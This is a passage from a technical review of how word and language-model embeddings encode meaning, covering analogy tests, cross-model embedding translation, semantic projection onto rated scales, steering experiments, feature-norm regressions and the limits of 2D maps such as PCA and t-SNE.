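He also tried solvers that ignore the arrow. Returning the nearest neighbour of b, whatever a and a* were, scored 0.70 on plurals, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". Even moving in the opposite direction scored 0.45. Over all the relations, the nearest neighbour alone scored 0.24 and the full method 0.60, so the arrow helps, but less than the 0.60 alone suggests. Reversing the questions is another check, because the same arrow should work equally well backwards. For common capitals, accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.53. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that accuracy in GloVe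 and word2vec also depended on how close the answer was to the starting word.

Levy and Goldberg had a simpler way of describing the method. For vectors of length 1, maximising the cosine above is the same as maximising

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

The full method picks a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". Matching only the direction of the arrow between words, without requiring the answer to be near any of them, scored just 14.5% on the Google set, presumably because many feminine words lie in roughly the right direction from "king" and few of them are royal. On a different test, which involves ranking a short list of related word pairs, direction alone did better than the full method, 44.8% against 38.5%. The direction seems to carry some information about the kind of relation, but nearness is needed to identify the specific word.

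The exclusion rule has also misled people about bias. In a well-known example, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" is completed with "homemaker". Nissim and colleagues got that answer too, but when they allowed the input words as answers, the result was "computer programmer". "He is to doctor as she is to" gave "nurse" under the usual rule and "doctor" without it. They object that the usual code cannot return the unbiased answer. They don't deny that embeddings contain human biases, for which there is other evidence. They also describe a study in which the researchers accidentally asked their questions the wrong way round and still found the biased answers they expected, by reading further down the list of candidates. The same risk of finding what one expects led researchers to prefer intruder tests to free labelling.

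### Which relations work

Accuracy varies widely by relation. The table gives Levy and Goldberg's results for word2vec and for their count vectors, whose coordinates have labels. They used an improved formula that multiplies and divides the three similarities instead of adding and subtracting them.

| Relation | Example | word2vec | Count vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common capitals | Athens, Greece | 91% | 99% |
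| Nationalities | Albania, Albanian | 89% | 91% |
| Comparatives | bad, worse | 86% | 78% |
| Gender | boy, girl | 76% | 60% |
| Plural nouns | banana, bananas | 72% | 76% |
| Past tense | dancing, danced | 66% | 49% |
| Cities and states | Chicago, Illinois | 57% | 65% |
| Opposites with "un-" | acceptable, unacceptable | 37% | 29% |
| Adverbs | amazing, amazingly | 24% | 14% |
| Currencies | Algeria, dinar | 15% | 11% |

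Whether a relation belongs to grammar, geography or vocabulary is a poor predictor of which analogies work. Comparatives work and adverbs mostly fail, though both are grammatical. Similarly, capitals work and currencies mostly fail, though both are facts about countries. The average score therefore depends heavily on which relations the test includes and how many questions each one has. "All capitals" has 4,524 questions, while gender has 506.

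Some relations can't be represented exactly by a constant offset between word vectors. If the same offset led from Chicago to Illinois and from Springfield to Illinois, the two cities would need identical vectors. Cycles have a similar problem, because twelve equal steps from each month to the next would return to the start only if each step had length zero. A nearest-word test can still give the right answer when the offset is inexact, if the right word has no close competitors. This seems to explain why Linzen's scores were 0.69 from city to state but 0.17 from state to city, since each state has many cities to choose from.

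Word2vec wrongly answered "Fresno" 82 times in the questions on cities and states, as if it were the typical American place. In the questions about verbs, errors with the right verb in the wrong form were over ten times as common as errors with the wrong verb in the right form. It is evidently easier to stay near the right verb than to move from it in the direction of the right form.

Overall, the multiplying formula scored 66.7% with word2vec and 68.2% with the count vectors. Analogies therefore work about equally well whether or not the coordinates have labels. With count vectors, which have them, one can also look up what a relation consists of. When Levy and Goldberg multiplied the vectors for "yen" and "ruble" position by position, the largest products were at neighbours such as "devalue", "banknote" and "denominated". The same multiplication in word2vec would give only a list of position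 numbers, because its coordinates have no labels.

### Why co-occurrence produces arrows

Word2vec isn't trained on analogies, so its partial success with them needs an explanation. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simplified model in which every word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female. Let M(i, j) be the ratio of how often words i and j occur together to how often they would by chance. The model assumes that each attribute multiplies this ratio by its own factor, independently of the others.

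For instance, take the neighbour "tiara", and suppose that being female multiplies a word's ratio by 4 and being royal multiplies it by 8.

| Word | Ratio for "tiara" | Logarithm (base 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man | 0.25 | −2 |
| woman | 1 | 0 |
| king | 2 | 1 |
| queen | 8 | 3 |

With the ratios themselves, king − man + woman is 2.75, far from the queen's 8. With the logarithms it is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, which is exactly right. Logarithms turn products into sums:

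log M(i, j) = log P₁(i, j) + log P₂(i, j) + … + log P_d(i, j)

where P₁ is the factor due to the first attribute of the two words, P₂ that due to the second, and so on. Switching one attribute of word i changes one term of the sum, by an amount that doesn't depend on the word's other attributes. The change from male to female is therefore the same for commoners and monarchs, for every possible neighbour at once, and the arrows are parallel.

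In this model the arithmetic is exact for logarithms, however strong the attributes are. For the plain ratios it holds only when the attributes have weak effects of similar size and the embedding has few coordinates. As predicted, in the comparison with Wikipedia, vectors built from logarithms gave more correct answers to analogies than vectors built from the ratios. The theory also explains the odd earlier finding that analogies still work after every pairing of the words concerned, such as "king" with "queen", is deleted from the corpus. An arrow depends on each word's co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, so removing a few entries changes it little.

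Word2vec's loss would be lowest if its dot products equalled these logarithms (give or take some weighting), but a few hundred coordinates can't reproduce a table for thousands of words. What the training keeps is the subject of Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. The obvious guess, that it keeps the best least-squares approximation to the logarithms, is badly wrong. Vectors made in that way scored 8.4% on the Google set, where word2vec scored 68.0%. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never meet, so the approximation spends most of its effort on rare pairs. (Korchinski and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.01 before taking logarithms.)

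Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's loss with a close approximation that they could solve exactly. With suitable weights, its target for words i and j is

(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The target is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts and −2 for words that never do, so nothing runs off to infinity. Vectors trained on the approximate loss scored 65.1%. The solution also describes the order of learning. Training picks up the principal components of the target table one at a time, the strongest first. In word2vec itself, the first three components corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. The words nearest to the hundredth began "il, northern, di, worker, laid".

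A relation's arrow is a mixture of these components. For about 30 pairs such as "went" and "going", the arrows behaved like one shared arrow plus random noise. A few strong components supplied most of the shared part, and several of them related to history or change over time. As training added weaker components, the shared part first strengthened relative to the noise, then weakened. This fits the test results well, because a relation's arrows have a common direction but the direction of any single arrow can differ greatly from it. Averaging many arrows should cancel much of the noise, which makes the average a better candidate for a named direction than a single arrow such as "woman" minus "man".

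The same work shows another weakness of the scoring. With more coordinates, words have fewer close neighbours, so "Tokyo" can remain the nearest word to Japan + (Paris − France) even as the sum moves further from it. Scores can therefore stay high while the arrows from country to capital match less closely.

There is less evidence about relations inside larger models. Korchinski and colleagues regard word vectors as the simplest case of the linear structure found in large language models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the theory to models that predict the next token, and argues that concepts emerge there too as principal components of the training data's statistics. Its derivation is for a simplified model, so it explains how a language model could acquire such directions but doesn't measure how many relations have one. Language models' results on analogy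 tests are also uneven, and *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that they generally do worse on purely semantic analogies than on sets that include grammatical ones.

### Translating one model's embeddings into another's

If these patterns come from language itself, different models trained on different texts should arrive at similar ones, even when their coordinates are unrelated. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, is the conjecture that capable networks converge on a common representation of the world. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a strong version of it to text embeddings. Its translator, vec2vec, learned to convert between the embeddings of two models using a collection from each, computed from different texts, without any examples of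 the same text embedded by both.

An input network A₁ converts an embedding u from the first model into a shared space, a common network T processes it, and an output network B₂ converts the result into the second model's format:

translation of u = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

Training has no correct translations to learn from, so it relies on four requirements. A rival network must be unable to tell the translations from real embeddings of the second model. An embedding sent through the shared space and back to its own format must return unchanged. An embedding translated to the other model and back must also return unchanged. Finally, translation must preserve the dot product of any two embeddings. The task is like aligning two unlabelled maps of the same coastline, which match in only one way if the coastline is irregular enough.

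To score a translation, Jha and colleagues found the nearest to it of 8,192 real embeddings from the second model and checked whether that embedding belonged to the same text. Guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 attempts. GTE, E5 and Stella are built on BERT, GTR on T5 and Granite on RoBERTa. CLIP, an image and text model, has embeddings with a different number of coordinates, so one can't compare them with the other models' embeddings without translating them first.

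| From → to | Correct match, untranslated | Correct match, translated | Average cosine, translated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTE → GTR | 0% | 91% | 0.75 |
| Granite → Stella | 0% | 98% | 0.79 |
| E5 → GTR | 0% | 82% | 0.74 |
| GTE → E5 | 100% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Stella → GTE | 100% | 100% | 0.92 |
| CLIP → Granite | – | 72% | 0.74 |
| GTE → CLIP | – | 0% | 0.62 |

The share of texts matched correctly is much better evidence than the average cosine. In translating embeddings from Granite to GTE, a standard matching algorithm reached an average cosine of 0.85 without matching texts correctly, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and matched 95% of them. Evidently, even the wrong GTE embeddings are close to the right one.

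When two models have different ancestors, translated vectors can nearly always be matched to their text, whereas untranslated ones are useless for matching. This is strong evidence that text embedding models share a pattern of similarities that doesn't depend on their coordinates. Jha and colleagues also translated the embeddings of 50 company emails and turned them back into rough text. For some pairs of models, they recovered information from as many as 80% of the emails, without access to the model that had produced the embeddings.

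The success has limits. The translators were trained on search questions and Wikipedia answers. When translating between models from different families, they matched 1% to 60% of texts from medical records. With 10,000 GTE embeddings instead of a million, the match rate for GTE to GTR fell to 1%, though 50,000 were enough for 81%. Training was also unstable, so the published figures come from the best of several starts. They show that a translation exists, but not how well a typical run performs.

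These scores are for whole passages, so they don't directly test whether arrows between words agree. A linear translation L keeps parallel arrows parallel, because L(a* − a) = L(a*) − L(a). Vec2vec's networks are not linear, so they aren't guaranteed to do this. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations.

### How much do models converge?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) challenge the broader hypothesis, which covers images as well as text. They argue that common measures of agreement automatically give larger models higher scores.

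One cause is width. Suppose two models have embeddings of d₁ and d₂ coordinates that are pure, unrelated noise, each coordinate with variance 1, and we compare them on n items. The squared correlations between the coordinates of one and those of the other should add up to nothing. On average, they add up to

d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

Accidental correlation increases with the number of coordinates, and some of the models in the debate had eight times as many coordinates as there were items. Deeper models also make a high score by chance more likely, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two models with 24 and 32 layers, the reported score is the highest of 768.

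Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. The threshold τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. A real score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 shrinks to 0.17.

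They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models and 1,024 images with text. Before the correction, measures that use all the similarities in a space at once seemed to show that better language models agree more with image models. For one of these measures, linear CKA, the correction lowered the correlation between agreement and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another kind of measure is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both spaces. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. Increasingly capable models therefore agree on which items are near each other, but agreement on the distances between close neighbours disappeared after the correction.

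Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the hypothesis, since spaces with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) continues in this direction by pairing each measure of which items are related with a version that also takes distances into account.

The criticism doesn't undermine Jha and colleagues' main result. The probability of picking the right text from 8,192 by chance doesn't rise with the number of coordinates. Their best results are also for pairs of text models, while Gröger and colleagues compared language models with image and video models. Text models with similar training may well share more than neighbourhoods, because vec2vec failed completely when Jha and colleagues removed the requirement to preserve dot products. There is much weaker support for the claim that a universal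 geometry extends across media. CLIP is the only model in the translation experiments that was trained partly on images, and its results range from 72% to zero.

### Coordinates that models inherit

Rotating a model's vectors would not change its analogy scores or neighbours, and a translator could learn to undo the rotation. Most of this evidence therefore has no bearing on single coordinates. The exception is the column of untranslated matches, where GTE's raw vectors match their E5 counterparts without translation. Randomly rotating one of the two sets would break these matches.

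The coordinates probably match because both models started from BERT. Its axes may have been arbitrary, but further training evidently left them largely in place. A label that fitted coordinate 17 of GTE would therefore be worth trying on coordinate 17 of E5. The match doesn't make such a label more likely to exist, since two copies of a randomly rotated model would also agree coordinate by coordinate.

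## Comparing embeddings with human ratings and feature lists

Two models can have similar embeddings that don't match human judgements. To test for that match, researchers use two kinds of numerical data. In rating studies, people place words on a scale, for example from safe to dangerous. Feature norms are datasets in which people have listed or rated many properties for each word, such as that a raven is a bird or that coffee has a strong smell. Researchers can compare a rating scale with a single direction in the embedding. Reproducing a feature norm means predicting dozens or thousands of properties at once, and it is much easier to get a good score for the wrong reason on that task.

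### Building a named direction

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, built directions for 17 properties in 300-number GloVe vectors. For size, they chose the seed words "large", "big" and "huge" for one end of the scale and "small", "little" and "tiny" for the other. Subtracting each small word from each large word gives nine arrows, and their average is the direction. This is the same as subtracting the average small word from the average large word:

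d = (large + big + huge)/3 − (small + little + tiny)/3

Any other word x then gets a score, its projection onto the direction:

score = (x · d) / |d|

The averaging matters because single arrows vary so much, as they do in analogy tests. The cosine between an arrow and the mean of the other eight for the same property averaged 0.53, an angle of about 58 degrees. The cosine between an arrow and the mean arrow for a different property was only 0.095.

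Here is an invented example with two coordinates and two seed words at each end. Let "big" be (2, 3), "huge" (4, 3), "small" (1, −1) and "tiny" (−1, −1). The words for large average (3, 3) and the words for small average (0, −1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Animal | Vector | Size score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mouse | (1, −2) | (3 − 8)/5 = −1.0 |
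| horse | (3, 1) | (9 + 4)/5 = 2.6 |
| tiger | (−1, 4) | (−3 + 16)/5 = 2.6 |
| whale | (2, 5) | (6 + 20)/5 = 5.2 |

"Horse" and "tiger" have the same value on the size direction, although their vectors are nearly at right angles (their cosine is 0.08). A named direction compares words in only one respect, so two words can match on it even when their cosine similarity, which measures overall likeness, is low.

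### How well directions match ratings

For each test, Grand and colleagues asked 25 people to rate the members of one category, such as animals, cities or sports, on one property. They dropped four combinations of category and property on which people hardly agreed, leaving 52. They measured success by the correlation r between the ratings and the projections. It is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none, and its square is the share of the variation in the ratings that the projections account for.

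The median correlation was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. The best was 0.94, for first names by gender. The worst were −0.15, for cities by cost, and −0.12, for professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors. Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall, since correcting for it raises the median only to 0.52. A typical direction therefore accounts for about 27% of the explainable variation in the ratings. It ordered 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

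Obvious cases like whales and mice explain only part of the successes. In the 32 tests with statistically significant results, removing the ten items with the most extreme ratings lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, but people also agreed less about the remaining items. The method needed words from both ends of the scale. Projecting onto the average of the words from one end, such as the large words alone, gave a median correlation of 0.06 across all the properties. "Big" and "small" occur in many of the same contexts, so their vectors presumably share much that is unrelated to size, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

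These modest correlations are good evidence for two reasons. The researchers fixed each direction without using the ratings, so they couldn't fit it to noise. Each test also compared items within one category, for example by ordering animals by danger, so an embedding couldn't score well just by separating animals from clothes.

GloVe did better than the alternatives, which had median correlations of 0.42 (BERT), 0.41 (FastText), 0.33 (word2vec) and 0.26 (ELMo, an early language model).

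### When the seed words fail

Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, reused these ratings to find where seed words fail. Their score is again the share of pairs in the correct order. With GloVe, seed words did no better than guessing for sports by speed (46%), US states by cost (46%) and animals by intelligence (48%). The average was 64%, only six points above the 58% scored by ordering the words by how common they are.

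Some of the errors are easy to explain. "Mammoth" scored far too high on size, perhaps because it is also an adjective meaning enormous. It is harder to explain others, such as why the seed direction ranked the ant third of 13 animals, above the seal, the dog and the monkey.

One remedy is to use some of the human ratings to adjust the direction. Erk and Apidianaki looked for a direction f that makes this sum small:

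α Σ (wᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)² + (1 − α)(1 − cos(d, f))

Here wᵢ is the vector of word i, yᵢ is its average rating, d is the seed direction, and c and b adjust the units. The first part fits f to the ratings, the second keeps f close to d, and α sets the balance between them. The most successful version also added the seed words to the rated words and gave them extreme ratings.

The second part is essential because f has 300 adjustable numbers and at most 50 ratings to match, so without it f could match any set of ratings. When Erk and Apidianaki randomly reassigned the ratings to different words, they still found a direction that fitted perfectly every time. On words left out of the fit, directions based on ratings alone ordered only 54% of pairs correctly.

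Combining the ratings with the seed words raised the average from 64% to 80%. The worst fifth of the seed directions gained 27.3 points and the best fifth gained 1.7. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, which compares each new word mostly with words used in the fit. If the fit has put those words in the right order, a method that placed every new word in the middle of the scale would get 75% of these comparisons right without telling any two new words apart.

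Two published rankings avoid this problem because they contain only new words. Adding ratings raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 63% to 82% for the 13 animals ranked by size, but lowers it from 79% to 73% for 21 items of clothing ranked by wealth. For formality and complexity, where the seed words already scored 73% and 74% with GloVe, adding ratings brought no improvement. Human ratings can evidently improve some bad directions, but 16 points probably overstates the typical benefit.

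### Scales in a language model's own embeddings

GloVe is a decade old and does not generate text. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) applied the same method to the tables of token vectors in generative language models. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and built 28 directions, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each from ten pairs of opposites. Correlations with ratings of 301 words from a survey of 1,750 Americans ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

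These 28 successes are not independent. Since the 1950s, psychologists have known that people's ratings on many scales largely reduce to three: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. People who call something soft also tend to call it kind, for example. Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar reduction in the models. Three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in the projections, compared with the 11% expected from three of 28 unrelated scales. The first component was clearly good–bad. The second was closer to vibrancy than to strength, and the scales that ranked highest on it were blank–colourful and bland–savoury.

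A direction can therefore measure the quality it is named after and also measure others. For example, a word may score high on "kind" mainly because it is pleasant in general. This overlap follows human usage, so it isn't just a defect of the embedding. The more strongly two scales were correlated in the survey, the larger the cosine between their directions tended to be, with a correlation of 0.76. Whitening the vectors, which is the first step of ICA, reduced agreement with the human ratings by about 20%.

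Overlap also has consequences for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour along one scale, which researchers call steering. If the directions d₁ and d₂ have length 1, moving a word's vector w by an amount c along the first changes its score on the second as well:

(w + c d₁) · d₂ = w · d₂ + c cos(d₁, d₂)

If two scales have a cosine of 0.3, pushing a word's vector by 0.35 along one necessarily shifts it by 0.105 along the other. Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the model's answers would shift too. For example, they pushed the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", restored its original length, and asked the model whether it associated the word more with "kind" or "cruel". Across all pairs of scales, the effect on the second scale grew in proportion to the cosine. In the smallest model, it averaged about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The larger models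 showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

### Emotion words

Several studies in 2026 looked for emotional scales deeper inside language models. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for valence (how pleasant something is) and arousal (how agitated or excited). They fed Llama 3.1 8B comments that annotators had labelled with 27 emotions, averaged the internal vectors for each emotion, and subtracted the average for neutral comments. Then they fitted two directions to the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion names. On those 27 emotions, the fit gave correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

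For a harder test, Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words onto the two directions and compared the results with human ratings. The best layer reached a correlation of 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. They explain that arousal depends on the situation, which a word on its own doesn't convey. Another likely reason is that a fit to 27 points can match those points closely without holding for other words, much like Erk and Apidianaki's fits to ratings alone.

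They also steered the model along both directions while it continued stories and answered questions, and used a separate program to rate the tone of its output on a five-point scale. Pushing towards arousal raised arousal by 0.50 and left valence (pleasantness) almost unchanged. Pushing towards higher valence raised valence by 0.75 but also raised arousal by 0.49, so the direction's name again describes only part of what it does.

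*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) compared whole arrangements of emotions instead of single scales. Choi and Weber treated two emotions as far apart if a simple classifier could easily distinguish their internal vectors. They drew a two-dimensional layout from these distances, then rotated and resized it to match human ratings of valence and arousal. The layout matched the ratings better than expected from shuffled labels in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B. The arrangement was also modestly curved, so straight directions approximate it well but not exactly.

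### Predicting whole lists of features

Researchers use named directions to test one property at a time, while property inference tries to predict all of a word's entries in a feature norm, a dataset of features that people listed or rated. In the McRae norms, people listed the features of 541 concrete nouns. The features listed for a raven include being a bird, an animal and a scavenger. The Buchanan norms list features for 4,436 concepts of all kinds. In the Binder norms, people rated 535 words from 0 to 6 on 65 features, such as taste, sound and fear.

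The usual method is a regression that squeezes the embedding through a bottleneck:

Y ≈ X W C

Each row of X is the embedding of one word. The matrix W reduces each embedding to k numbers, chosen to vary with the features, and C turns those numbers into a prediction for every feature. Researchers fit W and C on most of the words and test them on the rest. They commonly conclude that the embedding encodes the features if the predictions are good.

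In *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) mapped BERT embeddings onto the 65 Binder features to describe how words changed in meaning between the 1910s and the 2000s. "Plane" scored higher on motion and hearing as it came to mean an aircraft, and "terrific" scored lower on fear and harm and higher on happiness. These profiles are readable and agree with the dictionary. On a test of how much 37 words had changed, the Binder features had a correlation of 0.667, only slightly better than the 0.645 for the unmapped embeddings. The mapping evidently made the changes easier to describe without losing much information.

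### Scores for features that mean nothing

In *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025), Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues tested whether good predictions justify the usual conclusion. They predicted all three norms from BERT's 768-number starting vectors. For McRae and Buchanan, they took the ten features with the highest predicted values and compared them to the features people had listed. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of the ten that people had listed with the share of the listed features that appear among the ten. For Binder, they used the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

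They then ran the same regression with several controls. One kept the number of features each word had but chose the features at random. Another filled the table with random numbers. To find the best result the method could give, they also predicted each norm from itself, so that the input contained all the information in the output.

| | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real features | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
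| Ceiling for real features | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled features | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Ceiling for shuffled features | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Real score as share of ceiling | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled score as share of ceiling | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The low ceilings make scores hard to compare across norms. McRae's 0.25 is well below Binder's 0.74, but it is closer to its own ceiling, the best score the regression can reach. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the McRae ceiling mainly to rare features, since 67% of the features belong to only one noun and can't be learned when that noun is in the test set. But those features make up only about 23% of the noun–feature pairs, so much of the loss must come from the regression itself, which is trained on fewer than 500 nouns and has to pass 2,526 features through 25 numbers.

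*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with three of the same authors, draws a harsher conclusion from the same figures. It says that property inference "failed" and that shuffled features "reached nearly the same scores as the original system". The table doesn't support the second statement, because the scores for shuffled features were 33% to 41% of those for real ones. Even when measured against their own ceilings, shuffled features fall short by 16 points for McRae and about 30 for the other two norms.

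The regression scored 0.10 on shuffled features, even though a word's embedding contains no information about features assigned to it at random. Its correct guesses for new words must therefore be ones that would suit any word equally well. Such guesses would score about 0.005 if the shuffle had drawn evenly from all 2,526 McRae features. The higher score suggests that common features stayed common, so guessing the most common ones was often right. If so, the shuffled score is roughly what one gets by ignoring the embedding, and the rest of the real score depends on it. A regression forced to give every word the same answer would be a cleaner control, because real features may be more repetitive than shuffled ones.

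The same weakness probably explains why nonsense values scored almost as high as real ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced every Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the feature. These values scored 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings. For "dog", the values for taste, audition and consequential are 2, 5 and 10; for "coffee", they are 1, 2 and 7. The order is the same because long feature names get large values for most words. A regression can therefore rank the features well while learning little about the word. Much of the score for the real ratings may come from the same effect, since some features get high ratings for most words.

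In a third control, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers gave each McRae noun random categories but kept its other features. A raven, for example, might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, a smaller drop than one would expect, since categories are among the things that word embeddings capture best. The drop was small partly because most features were unchanged. The raven has three categories, while the average noun has about 13 features in all, so the model could still get credit for the rest. The total score is therefore a poor test of whether an embedding encodes categories. A better test would score the true and random categories separately from the other features.

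### Similar words or separate properties?

Herasimchyk and colleagues propose that the regression recovers which words are alike but not the individual properties that make them alike. They measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the norm were also its neighbours in the predicted features. The share was 37% for McRae, 18% for Buchanan and 56% for Binder, compared with 19%, 2% and 19% for shuffled features. If the comparison covers only the tenth of the words held out for each test, as seems likely, the shuffled scores are exactly what chance would produce. The nonsense values also scored much lower on this measure, with 30% for Binder. So the embeddings share information with the norms, and this measure separates that information from the artefacts far better than the feature scores do.

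A regression can use similarity between vectors to predict a property correctly, even if no direction in the embedding represents that property. If a raven's vector lies near those of the crow and the owl, the regression can predict that ravens have beaks because crows and owls do. The same method would give a wrong answer for a bird with an unusual property, but such errors barely change a score averaged over thousands of features.

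Grand and colleagues' correlations are less open to this objection. A dolphin and an alligator are similar in size but differ in how dangerous they are, so a single measure of overall similarity can't place them correctly on both scales. Groups within a category, such as insects among animals, could still raise the correlations, since most insects are small. But they can't explain why the same 50 or so items are ordered differently along different directions.

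### Predicted by the researcher, used by the model

Even a property with its own direction may play no part in what a model does. Suppose an embedding records size and danger in two coordinates, and the rest of the network computes its output from

2 × size + 0 × danger

A regression could predict danger perfectly from the embedding even if changing how the embedding represents danger never changed the model's output. A property may also be predictable without being recorded separately. If large animals tend to be dangerous, size alone will predict danger fairly well. Erk and Apidianaki point out that linguists may care only whether the information is there. Someone who wants to explain a model's behaviour also needs to know whether the model uses it, which they can test by changing the embedding and observing the output, as in the steering experiments.

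Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compared prediction and intervention in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal vectors for that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from formatting data to defrauding elderly people, and used the choices to score each activity. Projections onto the "blissful" direction correlated with these scores at 0.71, and projections onto the "hostile" direction at −0.74.

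The researchers also tested whether changing the vectors would change the model's choices. When they pushed the vectors for half of the activities towards "blissful", the scores of those activities rose by an average of 212 points, on a scale where the baseline examples ranged from 583 to 2,465. Pushing towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the directions that better predicted the model's choices also tended to change them more, with a correlation of 0.85.

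Such pushes are large, however. Sofroniew and colleagues used half the typical length of the model's internal vectors, and Kozlowski and colleagues used 35% of the length of a word's vector. An effect from a push that large proves that the network responds to the direction, but the direction may still contribute little to the network's ordinary answers. A closer test of whether the model uses a direction would be to remove the natural variation along it and check whether the model's normal choices change.

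## How faithful two-dimensional maps of embeddings are

Studies using seed words, feature norms and steering all draw on an embedding's hundreds or thousands of coordinates. To plot embeddings on a screen, people have to reduce each one to two coordinates, so the claim that embeddings help people visualise information depends on how much of the original pattern survives.

### Why a plane is too small

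Three points on a sheet of paper can all be equally far apart, but four can't. The closest they can come is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. With 768 coordinates, 769 points can be equally far apart. For example, the 768 points (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on are all √2 apart. A flat map of 100 of these points must place some pair at least nine times as far apart as another pair, even though the original distances are equal.

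Even a map that only keeps neighbours together, without preserving other distances, is impossible in general. On a plane, at most five points can share the same single nearest neighbour, because the lines from that neighbour to any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart. (At a smaller angle, one of the two would be closer to the other than to the shared neighbour.) In an embedding space, hundreds of points can share one. The average of the 768 points above, for example, is the nearest neighbour of all of them, because it is about 1 from each, while they are 1.41 from one another.

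Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied how many dimensions a map needs to place every pair of neighbours within some distance and every other pair beyond it. For almost all possible networks of neighbours, the number grows in proportion to the number of points. It grows much more slowly if each point has only a few neighbours, but it still exceeds two once there are enough points. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that two-dimensional maps preserve neighbours. Because most possible networks are random and texts are not, one has to measure real maps to find out how inaccurate they are.

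### PCA maps

The simplest map plots each item's position along the first two principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. This is an orthogonal projection, so it can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Two points that are far apart on a PCA map are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but points that look close may differ greatly along the components the map leaves out.

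How much a two-dimensional map leaves out depends on the data. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped several datasets in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. Two components accounted for 49% of the variance in data on mouse brain cells, which they had first reduced to 50 numbers per cell, and 6.6% in Wikipedia paragraphs.

### How t-SNE draws a map

The method t-SNE, from 2008, gives up on most distances and concentrates on neighbours. It begins in the full space by turning the distances from each item i into probabilities:

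p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of item i, and the sum covers every other item k. The probability is high for near items and close to zero for distant ones. The program sets the width σᵢ separately for each item, so that every item has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, which is called the perplexity.

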